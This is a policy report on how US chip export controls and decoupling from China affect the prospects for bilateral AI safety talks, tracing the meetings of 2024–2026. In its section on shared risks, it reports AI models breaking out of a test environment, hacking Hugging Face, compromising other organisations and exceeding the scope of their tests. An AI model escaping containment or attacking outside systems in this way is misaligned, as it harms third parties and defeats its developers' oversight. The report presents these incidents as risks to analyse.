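# Technology decoupling and the prospects for US–China AI safety cooperation

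## The technology split between the US and China, and the AI risks they share

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their AI industries developed using shared supplies of chips, tools and software, which both governments have been separating since 2022. This is usually called decoupling, the deliberate reduction of technological and commercial dependence between the two countries through export controls, bans, sanctions and domestic substitution. Meanwhile, both governments have come to fear some of the same risks from AI. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on the subject (the AI Dialogue), the first since a single round in Geneva in 2024.

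People who want a US–China safety agreement disagree about how decoupling affects its chances. Some think it destroys the trust and contacts an agreement would need. Others think control over scarce hardware is what is most likely to produce an agreement, or to make one verifiable.

### Who supplies the stack

AI models depend on the industries that supply chipmaking equipment, chips, chip software and data centres. Several of these industries contain a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that the state controlling them can deny others access.

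Chipmaking equipment is the clearest case. ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. Tokyo Electron of Japan and three American firms, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, supply much of the other equipment, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS. Chip designers use software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group survey of the AI stack, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) estimate that foreign firms still hold about three quarters of China's equipment market. But since mid-2024 the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36% a year in their home market, while sales there by the five leading foreign firms have shrunk by about 3% a year. Chinese factories also need foreign spare parts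 and servicing for the machines they already own, and a bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would force the Netherlands and Japan to restrict both.

Nvidia of California designs the leading AI chips and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85% of the market for this memory and Micron of the US has the rest, so US allies control more of this chokepoint than the US does. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them. Goujon and colleagues estimated that TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation is over 11 times what Huawei and SMIC have at 7 nanometres. Memory may constrain China sooner than chip manufacturing capacity. China's main hope for producing it, ChangXin Memory Technologies,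 was aiming to mass-produce a suitable type in 2026 but had yet to prove that it could.

Decoupling has gone furthest in AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the US controls. In the first half of 2026 its share was 34%, against 28% for Huawei, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributed the fall both to US restrictions and to Beijing, which promotes local chips and requires Chinese companies to seek approval before importing the Nvidia chips that US rules allow.

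China's share of its home chip market overstates its independence. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had passed half of that market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models. David Feith, who argues for strict controls, wrote in a June 2026 text for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

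American firms spent ten times as much as Chinese firms on data centres in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. Electricity does not hold China back, and Goujon and colleagues expect it to have more available for AI by 2030 than the US and its main partners combined. But Chinese developers are short of chips, and therefore of compute, the computing power for training and running models. They have made up part of the shortfall with smuggled chips and by renting Nvidia hardware in other countries. A US rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals.

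Models remain the least separated layer, and each country depends on the other for them. Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by three to fourteen months on an index by the research group Epoch AI. Some of that closeness comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. American companies, in turn, run Chinese models to save money. Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) for anyone to download, and their models accounted for 41% of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such files. No government can recall the weights once they are on a customer's own servers.

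China holds a chokepoint of its own beneath the whole stack, in refined minerals.

### What export controls do

An export control requires a government licence before specified goods, software or services can go to specified countries or users. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on applications. BIS can therefore tighten or loosen a control by changing how it reviews applications, without changing the list of goods. From 2022 it applied a presumption of denial to high-end AI chips for China, so a company could apply for a licence but would probably be refused. In January 2026 it moved some of these chips to case-by-case review, a change that Morgan Lewis called significant in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

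American rules also reach foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item that a Dutch or Taiwanese firm makes outside the US falls under US jurisdiction if certain American technology, software or equipment went into making it. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence for goods others can buy freely.

*Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, begins in August 2022 with limits on design software for the newest type of transistor. Far broader rules followed in October. The list below draws on CSIS's guide for the steps to 2024 and on its later essay, *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, for most of those in 2025.

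- October 2022: Washington required licences for advanced AI chips and for the equipment to make them.
- October 2023: BIS dropped a limit on chip-to-chip speed that Nvidia had designed around, brought Nvidia's China-only H800 and A800 chips under control, and extended the rules to 43 more countries.
- December 2024: BIS banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, widened its reach over foreign-made equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List.
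- April to June 2025: Washington blocked the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, then agreed to license it again as part of a truce in which China promised licences for rare earths.
- September to November 2025: the US extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, China answered with worldwide controls on rare earths, and each side suspended its new rules for a year.
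- January 2026: BIS opened the way for sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) set out.
- May 2026: BIS confirmed that sales of top chips to any company with a Chinese parent need a licence, wherever the subsidiary is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
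- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to chips in foreign data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies.

Export controls have tightened over four years, "albeit in fits and starts", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to CSIS's essay, the US had never treated them as bargaining chips before 2025, when both governments began imposing controls in order to trade them away.

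### The risks both governments have reason to fear

Misuse by non-state actors is the danger that officials name most readily. A terrorist group or criminal gang could use a capable model to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. An article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that such a model endangers everyone, wherever its developer is. US Treasury officials preparing the May 2026 summit listed "security and threats from nonstate actors" as an area for cooperation, according to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*. The cyber risk is already concrete, because Mythos, a model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, can find and exploit unknown software flaws at scale without human help.

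Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developers set and the developers fail to stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations the same month. Reports followed that Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had exceeded the scope of their tests. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* collects the cases, which show that the problem is not limited to one company or country. Hugging Face contained the July attack with a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, after commercial models refused to help because of their safety guardrails.

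The most political of the three dangers is an accident that one government mistakes for an attack. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes an AI system that issues a false warning or takes an unintended action in cyberspace. The other country reads it as deliberate, and neither has the time or information to find out before someone retaliates. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives no case of this between the two countries, and the scenario remains hypothetical. The Hugging Face breach makes it easier to picture, because if the same models had entered a Chinese utility's network, Beijing would have had only an American company's assurance that nobody sent them.

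Both governments have publicly acknowledged such risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in July 2026 Xi called for AI that stays "always under human control". But a shared risk may not affect both countries equally. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security firm 360, complained of "one-way transparency" because, while only the US has a model like Mythos, it can see China's software flaws but China cannot see America's. To Washington, that is partly an advantage. Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and has rejected calls to slow frontier development.

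### A ladder of cooperation

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the early 1960s, when the US shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Sharing made sense because both sides gained from fewer accidents and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Each possible form of cooperation on AI can be assessed in the same way, by whether both sides would benefit and what sensitive information it would reveal.

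| Rung | What each side must reveal | What each side must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking | Which risks worry it | That the other is not there only to stall or to probe |
| Exchanging test methods | How it looks for dangerous abilities, and so what it can detect | That the other will not use the tests to build those abilities |
| Alerting each other to incidents | Its own failures, quickly | That an alert is honest, and that the other will not exploit it |
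| Declaring norms | Almost nothing | That the other keeps its word when nobody is watching |
| Accepting verified limits on development | Data centre locations, training runs, possibly code | That inspectors and monitoring devices do only their stated job |

Talks can be official or Track 2, which are unofficial meetings between experts. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes little more than an exchange of technical practice, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls.

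A July 2026 text from the Carnegie Endowment counts methods of testing for dangerous capabilities among the most valuable things the US and China could share. But a test of whether a model can conduct cyberattacks can also help train a model to conduct them, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warned. Bucknall and colleagues came to a similar view. They judged written protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, easier to cooperate on than joint evaluations, because protocols contain what both sides already know.

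An alert is useful only if someone answers it. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

Norms are easier to declare than to enforce. In November 2024, Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government can observe whether the other is keeping that promise. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a worse precedent, the 2015 pledge against stealing trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Compliance depended on each government's intent, which neither trusted the other to judge, and the pledge did not last.

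The top rung differs from the rest because it requires verification, meaning that each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that shows how much this could involve. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a limit that some models of the time already exceeded. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve the run in writing. No government has come close to accepting this. Moving up the ladder does not require more trust along with more information. Verified limits require so much information because they assume that neither side believes the other, so they depend far less on trust than a declared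 norm, under which the parties share hardly any information.

### Two hypotheses about decoupling

Under the erosion hypothesis, technological separation weakens cooperation. Each new restriction gives the other government a reason to see safety proposals as attempts to hold it back, and reduces the contact through which experts learn what worries the other side. Xiao argues along these lines that both governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks, and that Chinese and American researchers already have fewer chances to meet.

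According to the chokepoint hypothesis, control of scarce hardware makes cooperation achievable because it provides leverage, the ability to win a concession by threatening a loss or offering relief from one, and gives inspectors something to count. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated and tracking AI hardware so that governments could still restrain advanced AI if they judged it necessary. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* attributes to Anthropic and to advocates of tough controls the related argument that the US can slow its own development only if China slows down in parallel.

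The chokepoint hypothesis has an inherent difficulty, because using a chokepoint gives the target a reason to escape it. According to CSIS, when Washington cut off chip-design software for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese substitutes, and the sense of urgency outlasted the restriction. Similarly, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who say of the latest measures that tighter controls would partly constrain access to compute and could also speed the move to domestic chips. Decoupling is therefore different from concentrated supply, and enough decoupling would end that concentration.

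A cancelled meeting or rejected proposal after a new restriction would be evidence for erosion if officials gave the restriction as their reason. So would researchers no longer attending because of new rules. Talks that open or deepen while controls tighten would be evidence against it. The chokepoint hypothesis would be supported if a government made a concession on AI safety in order to gain relief or avoid a loss, and then kept it. The truce of June 2025 showed that a government can use controls to obtain rare-earth licences, but it doesn't support this hypothesis because AI safety was not part of the deal.

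Both hypotheses could be right about different levels of cooperation. Erosion could damage talks and expert exchanges, while leverage could matter only for binding limits. The record is also short, and a general improvement in US–China relations could bring both looser controls and friendlier safety talks without either causing the other. The order of events and the reasons officials gave at the time are therefore better evidence than the fact that the two changed together.

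## How trade disputes have affected the official AI talks

American and Chinese officials have held two known rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed AI at four meetings since November 2024. New trade or technology restrictions preceded most of these talks and meetings, but there is no clear case of a restriction stopping one. It is harder to tell from outside whether the restrictions changed what officials discussed or how much progress they made.

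### Geneva and the long gap

The Geneva talks are the best evidence that chip controls can disrupt discussions of AI safety. The United States sent technical experts to discuss military uses of AI, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign-policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into political and trade concerns. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in its readout that its delegation had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

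China attended the meeting despite having new grounds for complaint. BIS had tightened its chip controls seven months earlier, and President Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors on the day of the meeting. It is impossible to separate the restrictions' effect on the drift in the talks from that of the choice of delegates, because a government that wants to protest about chips has good reason to send diplomats. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

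Biden and Xi issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, neither government made its restraint depend on the other's, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. That makes the statement a poor test of whether trade disputes affect the AI talks. Washington banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China the following month, but the statement had not set up any meetings or exchanges that Beijing could cancel in response.

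Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva talks and the next round. The tariff and rare-earth disputes of 2025 fell within that gap, so its timing, taken alone, supports the erosion hypothesis. But the US also changed presidents during the gap, and talks did not resume when the two governments agreed to a trade truce in autumn 2025. MacCarthy and Schonander place the turning point in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

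In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype or a pretext for denying China access. Later they began to worry, as Zhou Hongyi did, about an imbalance that left Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics systems exposed. The truce probably made a meeting easier to arrange, but a new AI model prompted the demand for one.

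### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments had not settled their dispute over chips when Trump visited Beijing in May. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, thought the visit was mainly meant to reaffirm an October 2025 pledge that neither side would take steps the other saw as major escalations, such as chip or rare-earth controls. As far as Triolo could tell, the leaders did not reaffirm it. When reporters asked about extending the truce, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer replied, "We'll see about that". Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, but Beijing was holding up purchases while its officials argued over whether the chips would deepen China's dependence.

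The leaders still agreed to AI talks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, announced a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". A settlement on chips was therefore not a precondition for talking about AI. Trade may still have mattered, because relations were improving overall. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, noted in the same forum that the US had eased some chip controls and that China had suspended its controls on rare earths until November.

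On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, though it later relaxed the order. China protested against trade curbs in July and against American tariffs on drones in August. On 7 September, less than two weeks before the dialogue took place, Beijing would still say only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to the Chinese news item *中美将举行人工智能对话？* ("Will China and the US hold an AI dialogue?", 2026).

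### AI on the trade agenda

The New York session took place on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs China's economic talks with the US, met Bessent and Greer. The state news agency Xinhua's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence, after three paragraphs on the economic talks. Four days after the session, a commerce ministry spokesperson described it as the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the words of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

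China's Ministry of Commerce also published a guide to the results of the whole round, which ran until 23 September. *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026) lists the results under ten headings. AI is seventh, after coal imports, a working group on agriculture and access for American banks, and before an extension of the truce and extra passenger flights. The ministry named He and Bessent as the leads of the AI Dialogue. They had agreed to hold the next session by the end of November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

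Beijing had moved AI from its diplomats to its trade negotiators. According to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks for the United States, but the Commerce Department writes the chip restrictions that China complains about. In Beijing, the same ministry objects to those restrictions and reports on the AI talks.

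Whatever the merits of linking the two subjects, putting AI under trade officials has had practical effects. It gives AI a channel that both governments use constantly, since the trade teams have met for eight rounds since 2025 and their leaders hold video calls in between. It also makes AI compete for time with tariffs and coal. A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with links to the Chinese state, expected them to work on these:

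- what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to;
- how to give China a full part in wider discussions of AI, and other countries a voice.

The first two are the questions that a working agreement would have to answer, and in September the negotiators put them off.

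It is also unclear who would answer them. After the mismatch in Geneva, MacCarthy and Schonander advised each government to pair senior officials with technical experts. They had heard a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, who sits on the Communist Party's highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee. They worried that this would make the first meeting too political. China instead sent He Lifeng, whose authority is in trade, and Xinhua named no technical experts on either side.

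### The Washington summit

Xi arrived in Washington as the trade round ended, and the presidents endorsed what Bessent and He had arranged. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House fact sheet agree on the main points: a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, another session soon, and a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though the governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

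The two announcements differ in wording. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council expected it "in November 2026" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason to look for a Chinese text before accepting an American account of what China has agreed to.

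Neither president gave up much. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for an alert. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because of the American lead in AI. The two sides extended their trade truce by only two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

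### The chip rule of November 2026

Two months later, the United States issued a major new restriction three days before the two presidents were due to meet with AI on the agenda. This is the closest thing to a test of whether restrictions derail talks, because one issued so close to the meeting could easily have done so.

In October China objected to a US ban on government agencies using DeepSeek, a Chinese model. On 6 November He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" to Bessent and Greer about recent US restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Four days later Bessent told an audience in New York that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the AI Dialogue. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control.

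The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November aimed at remote access, the renting of advanced chips in other countries. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need US licences to receive advanced chips, because Washington sees a high risk of illegal diversion to China through those countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule also requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies. The department issued it as an "interim final rule", which can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

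The timing may have had more to do with politics in Washington than with the summit. Bessent had spoken openly of his differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions.

Two Chinese ministries replied on 17 November. Guo Jiakun, speaking for the foreign ministry, accused the US of "typical economic coercion" and of breaking with the understandings the two sides had reached. The commerce ministry went further and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Washington had already issued the rule, so that condition left Beijing free to decide when, or whether, to act on the threat. In these reports neither ministry threatened the AI Dialogue or the summit. The commerce ministry could easily have done so, because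 the dialogue is part of its own trade mechanism and a session was due within two weeks.

The presidents met for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In the official readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI, and for AI to remain under human control. The readout does not mention chips, and on trade Xi asked only that the two sides "address each other's concerns".

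### Did the presidents agree on military AI?

In a CNBC interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a more specific result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His quotations in the Reuters account, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), differ on the agreement's scope. It first covers "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and later the launch of a "major military operation". A commitment about every military decision would apply to software that picks individual targets, while one about major operations might not.

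Xinhua's readout does not confirm the agreement in any of these forms. Xi's remark on human control was about AI in general and closely resembles what he had said publicly in July. It is quite possible that the presidents discussed military decisions and that Beijing chose not to publicise it. But the 2024 nuclear statement is better supported, because both governments affirmed it. The evidence for the broader commitment is one American official's description of a private conversation.

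Treasury Secretary Bessent also insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, that Chinese companies were ordering few of them, and that Washington had curtailed remote access. American officials, at least, therefore saw no conflict between tightening chip controls and announcing a safety agreement in the same week.

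### The missing November session

It is uncertain whether the AI Dialogue held the session promised for November. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as due. Neither Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should discuss next, still carried a note that the next session was set for November.

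There was no public sign of the session by that date, with six days left in the month. The governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange, which the loose wording of the American fact sheet would allow. The session may also have been delayed for ordinary scheduling reasons. A postponement would support the erosion hypothesis if Chinese officials blamed the chip rule for it, but neither ministry linked the two in its 17 November statement.

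### Trade measures and what followed them

The table sets the main trade and technology measures against the AI talks that came next.

| Measure | Next AI encounter | Apparent effect on the talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls of October 2023; tariffs of May 2024 | Geneva, May 2024 | The meeting went ahead, but trade complaints took up part of it |
| Ban on high-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | None for 17 months | Unclear, because the US also changed presidents |
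| Tariff and rare-earth fights of 2025 | None until half a year into the truce | There were no AI talks to interrupt |
| Approval of H200 sales, January 2026 | Beijing, May 2026 | The presidents agreed to open talks, though China was not buying the chips |
| Curbs on foreign access to Mythos, June 2026; drone tariffs, August 2026 | New York and Washington, September 2026 | The first session took place and the presidents endorsed an incident channel |
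| Remote-access rule, 16 November 2026 | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | The presidents met and discussed AI; no sign of a separate session by 24 November |

This record does not fit a simple version of the erosion hypothesis, in which each new restriction leads to one fewer meeting. It does not support the chokepoint hypothesis either. Washington offered better chips in January and cut off access to rented ones in November, and neither government has described any step on AI safety as a response to either move.

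Six cases are very few, though, and the recent ones are too similar to count as independent. All the encounters of 2026 took place during a truce, between two presidents who had worked hard to get on. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that while the two of them were in charge "we are never going to have a problem". The spring of 2025 would have been the real test of whether AI talks can survive a trade war, but there were no talks then. The record covers only restrictions that both sides were prepared to tolerate. Washington may even have gone ahead with the November rule because it judged that the relationship could withstand it, in which case the summit's survival is weak evidence of what a restriction would do in a worse year.

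Nobody can know how the Shenzhen meeting would have gone without the chip rule. It might have gone much the same, or Beijing might have signed a text on military AI or sent a team to settle which incidents need reporting. If a restriction does harm by discouraging a government from making an offer, outsiders will still see a friendly summit and an unbroken series of meetings.

The talks have produced little so far. Since May 2026 the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue, to open an incident channel, and, if Bessent is right, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Talking and declaring norms are the least demanding forms of cooperation. The incident channel has not yet been created and has no published thresholds. The negotiators had left definitions of serious risk and reporting deadlines for November, and these would have required each side to make commitments that the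 other could hold it to.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's Reuters report lists tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of the truce as topics for that meeting, but does not mention AI. Bessent spoke of approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". The truce expires on 10 January. If the presidents let it lapse, the AI Dialogue will face a rupture like the one in 2025, with the same two officials responsible for both the trade dispute and the AI talks.

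## How restrictions change each side's reading of safety proposals

Chinese officials kept attending AI talks after each new American restriction, but they may not have believed what they heard there, and may even have regarded American safety proposals as a trick. If restrictions have hurt the prospects for an agreement, they probably did so partly by making each government more suspicious of the other's motives.

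Chip controls affect how officials read safety proposals because officials use a government's behaviour in one field to guess what it wants in another. Washington has made ch  controls and AI safety easy to connect by treating both as national security matters. It justifies the controls on those grounds, and in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum that, as Xiao notes, put AI safety inside a national security framework too. A Chinese official who has watched Washington cite national security to deny China chips will wonder what the same government wants from a safety proposal.

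### The spiral model and its rival

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in the 1970s how suspicion of this kind can grow even between two governments that only want to be safe. In his spiral model, a step that one state takes to protect itself makes its rival feel less secure. The rival reads the step as hostile and responds in kind. The first state knows its own motives were defensive and assumes the rival knows this too, so it sees the response as unprovoked and concludes that the rival was hostile all along. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao applies John Herz's "security dilemma", an older and related idea, to AI and warns that abandoning all cooperation would leave neither country safer.

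The opposing view, which Jervis called the deterrence model, is that the hostility is real and each side is right to see it. A government that accepts the spiral model has reason to reassure its rival, while one that accepts the deterrence model has reason to press harder. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, argues that the hostility is real. It holds that Xi's drive for technological self-reliance is long-standing Communist Party doctrine that predates the American chip controls and so cannot be a response to them.

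The order of events counts against blaming Washington for the whole separation. But pressure can make an old aim more urgent. The search for Chinese chip-design software, for example, became more urgent after the brief American cut-off of 2025.

Neither model fits perfectly, because each side's suspicions are partly true. The US wants to stay ahead of China in AI, as its president says emphatically, and China wants the chips. It is unclear whether safety proposals are only a means to those ends.

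### Safety as another name for containment

Xi acknowledged the danger from AI and rejected the American approach to it in the same passage of a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called for early-warning systems and human control, then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". The summary does not name the US, though Chinese ministries use the same phrase about American restrictions.

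State-linked commentators are blunter. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* (2026), published a month after the presidents agreed to talks, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argues that because blocking technological exchange wins little support at home or abroad, some Americans portray China's AI industry as a security threat to justify containment. The same article calls for deeper cooperation with Washington on AI risks.

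Commentary of this kind is good evidence of the official line but poor evidence of what anyone privately believes. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in Track 2 talks, is a better guide to private views. It reports that many Chinese policy analysts find it hard to trust safety proposals from a government that treats China as a rival in a zero-sum contest and keeps tightening its access to compute. Some think Washington tends to seek guardrails when its lead is small and apply pressure when its lead is large. Others ask why the United States, if it is so worried about frontier AI, doesn't regulate its own companies first.

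Chinese experts also have worries that have little to do with trade, so looser chip controls would not remove them. Some fear that joint testing of models could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. Many doubt that an American promise would survive a change of president or a hostile Congress, and some expect that a later administration would use China's concessions to accuse it of breaking the rules.

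Mistrust may also matter more to Beijing than to Washington. Xiao argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. But China agreed to the AI Dialogue two months after the essay appeared, so the precondition is not a strict one. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that Chinese experts were "cautiously optimistic" about the agreement.

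Chinese officials have remained open to talks despite their suspicion. On 20 October 2026 the commerce ministry criticised an American order that barred civilian federal agencies from using Chinese AI, calling it a typical act of "overstretching the concept of national security". In the same statement, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry asked Washington to "make good use of" the AI Dialogue. Four days earlier, PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) had reported that China was also proposing restrictions on technology exports on national security grounds.

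### Talks as a route to chips

Many Americans suspect China comes to safety talks to get technology. They point to the Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegates were "motivated to lift export controls", according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie argues that the US should reject any "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap in AI, according to the news site Domino Theory.

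The record since Geneva only weakly supports the view that China wants safety talks mainly as a way to get American chips. China agreed to the AI Dialogue in May 2026 without winning any new relief from chip restrictions, and while it was still holding up purchases of the H200. A government seeking chips would probably have bought the ones on offer, but China may have been holding out for better ones or for chipmaking equipment.

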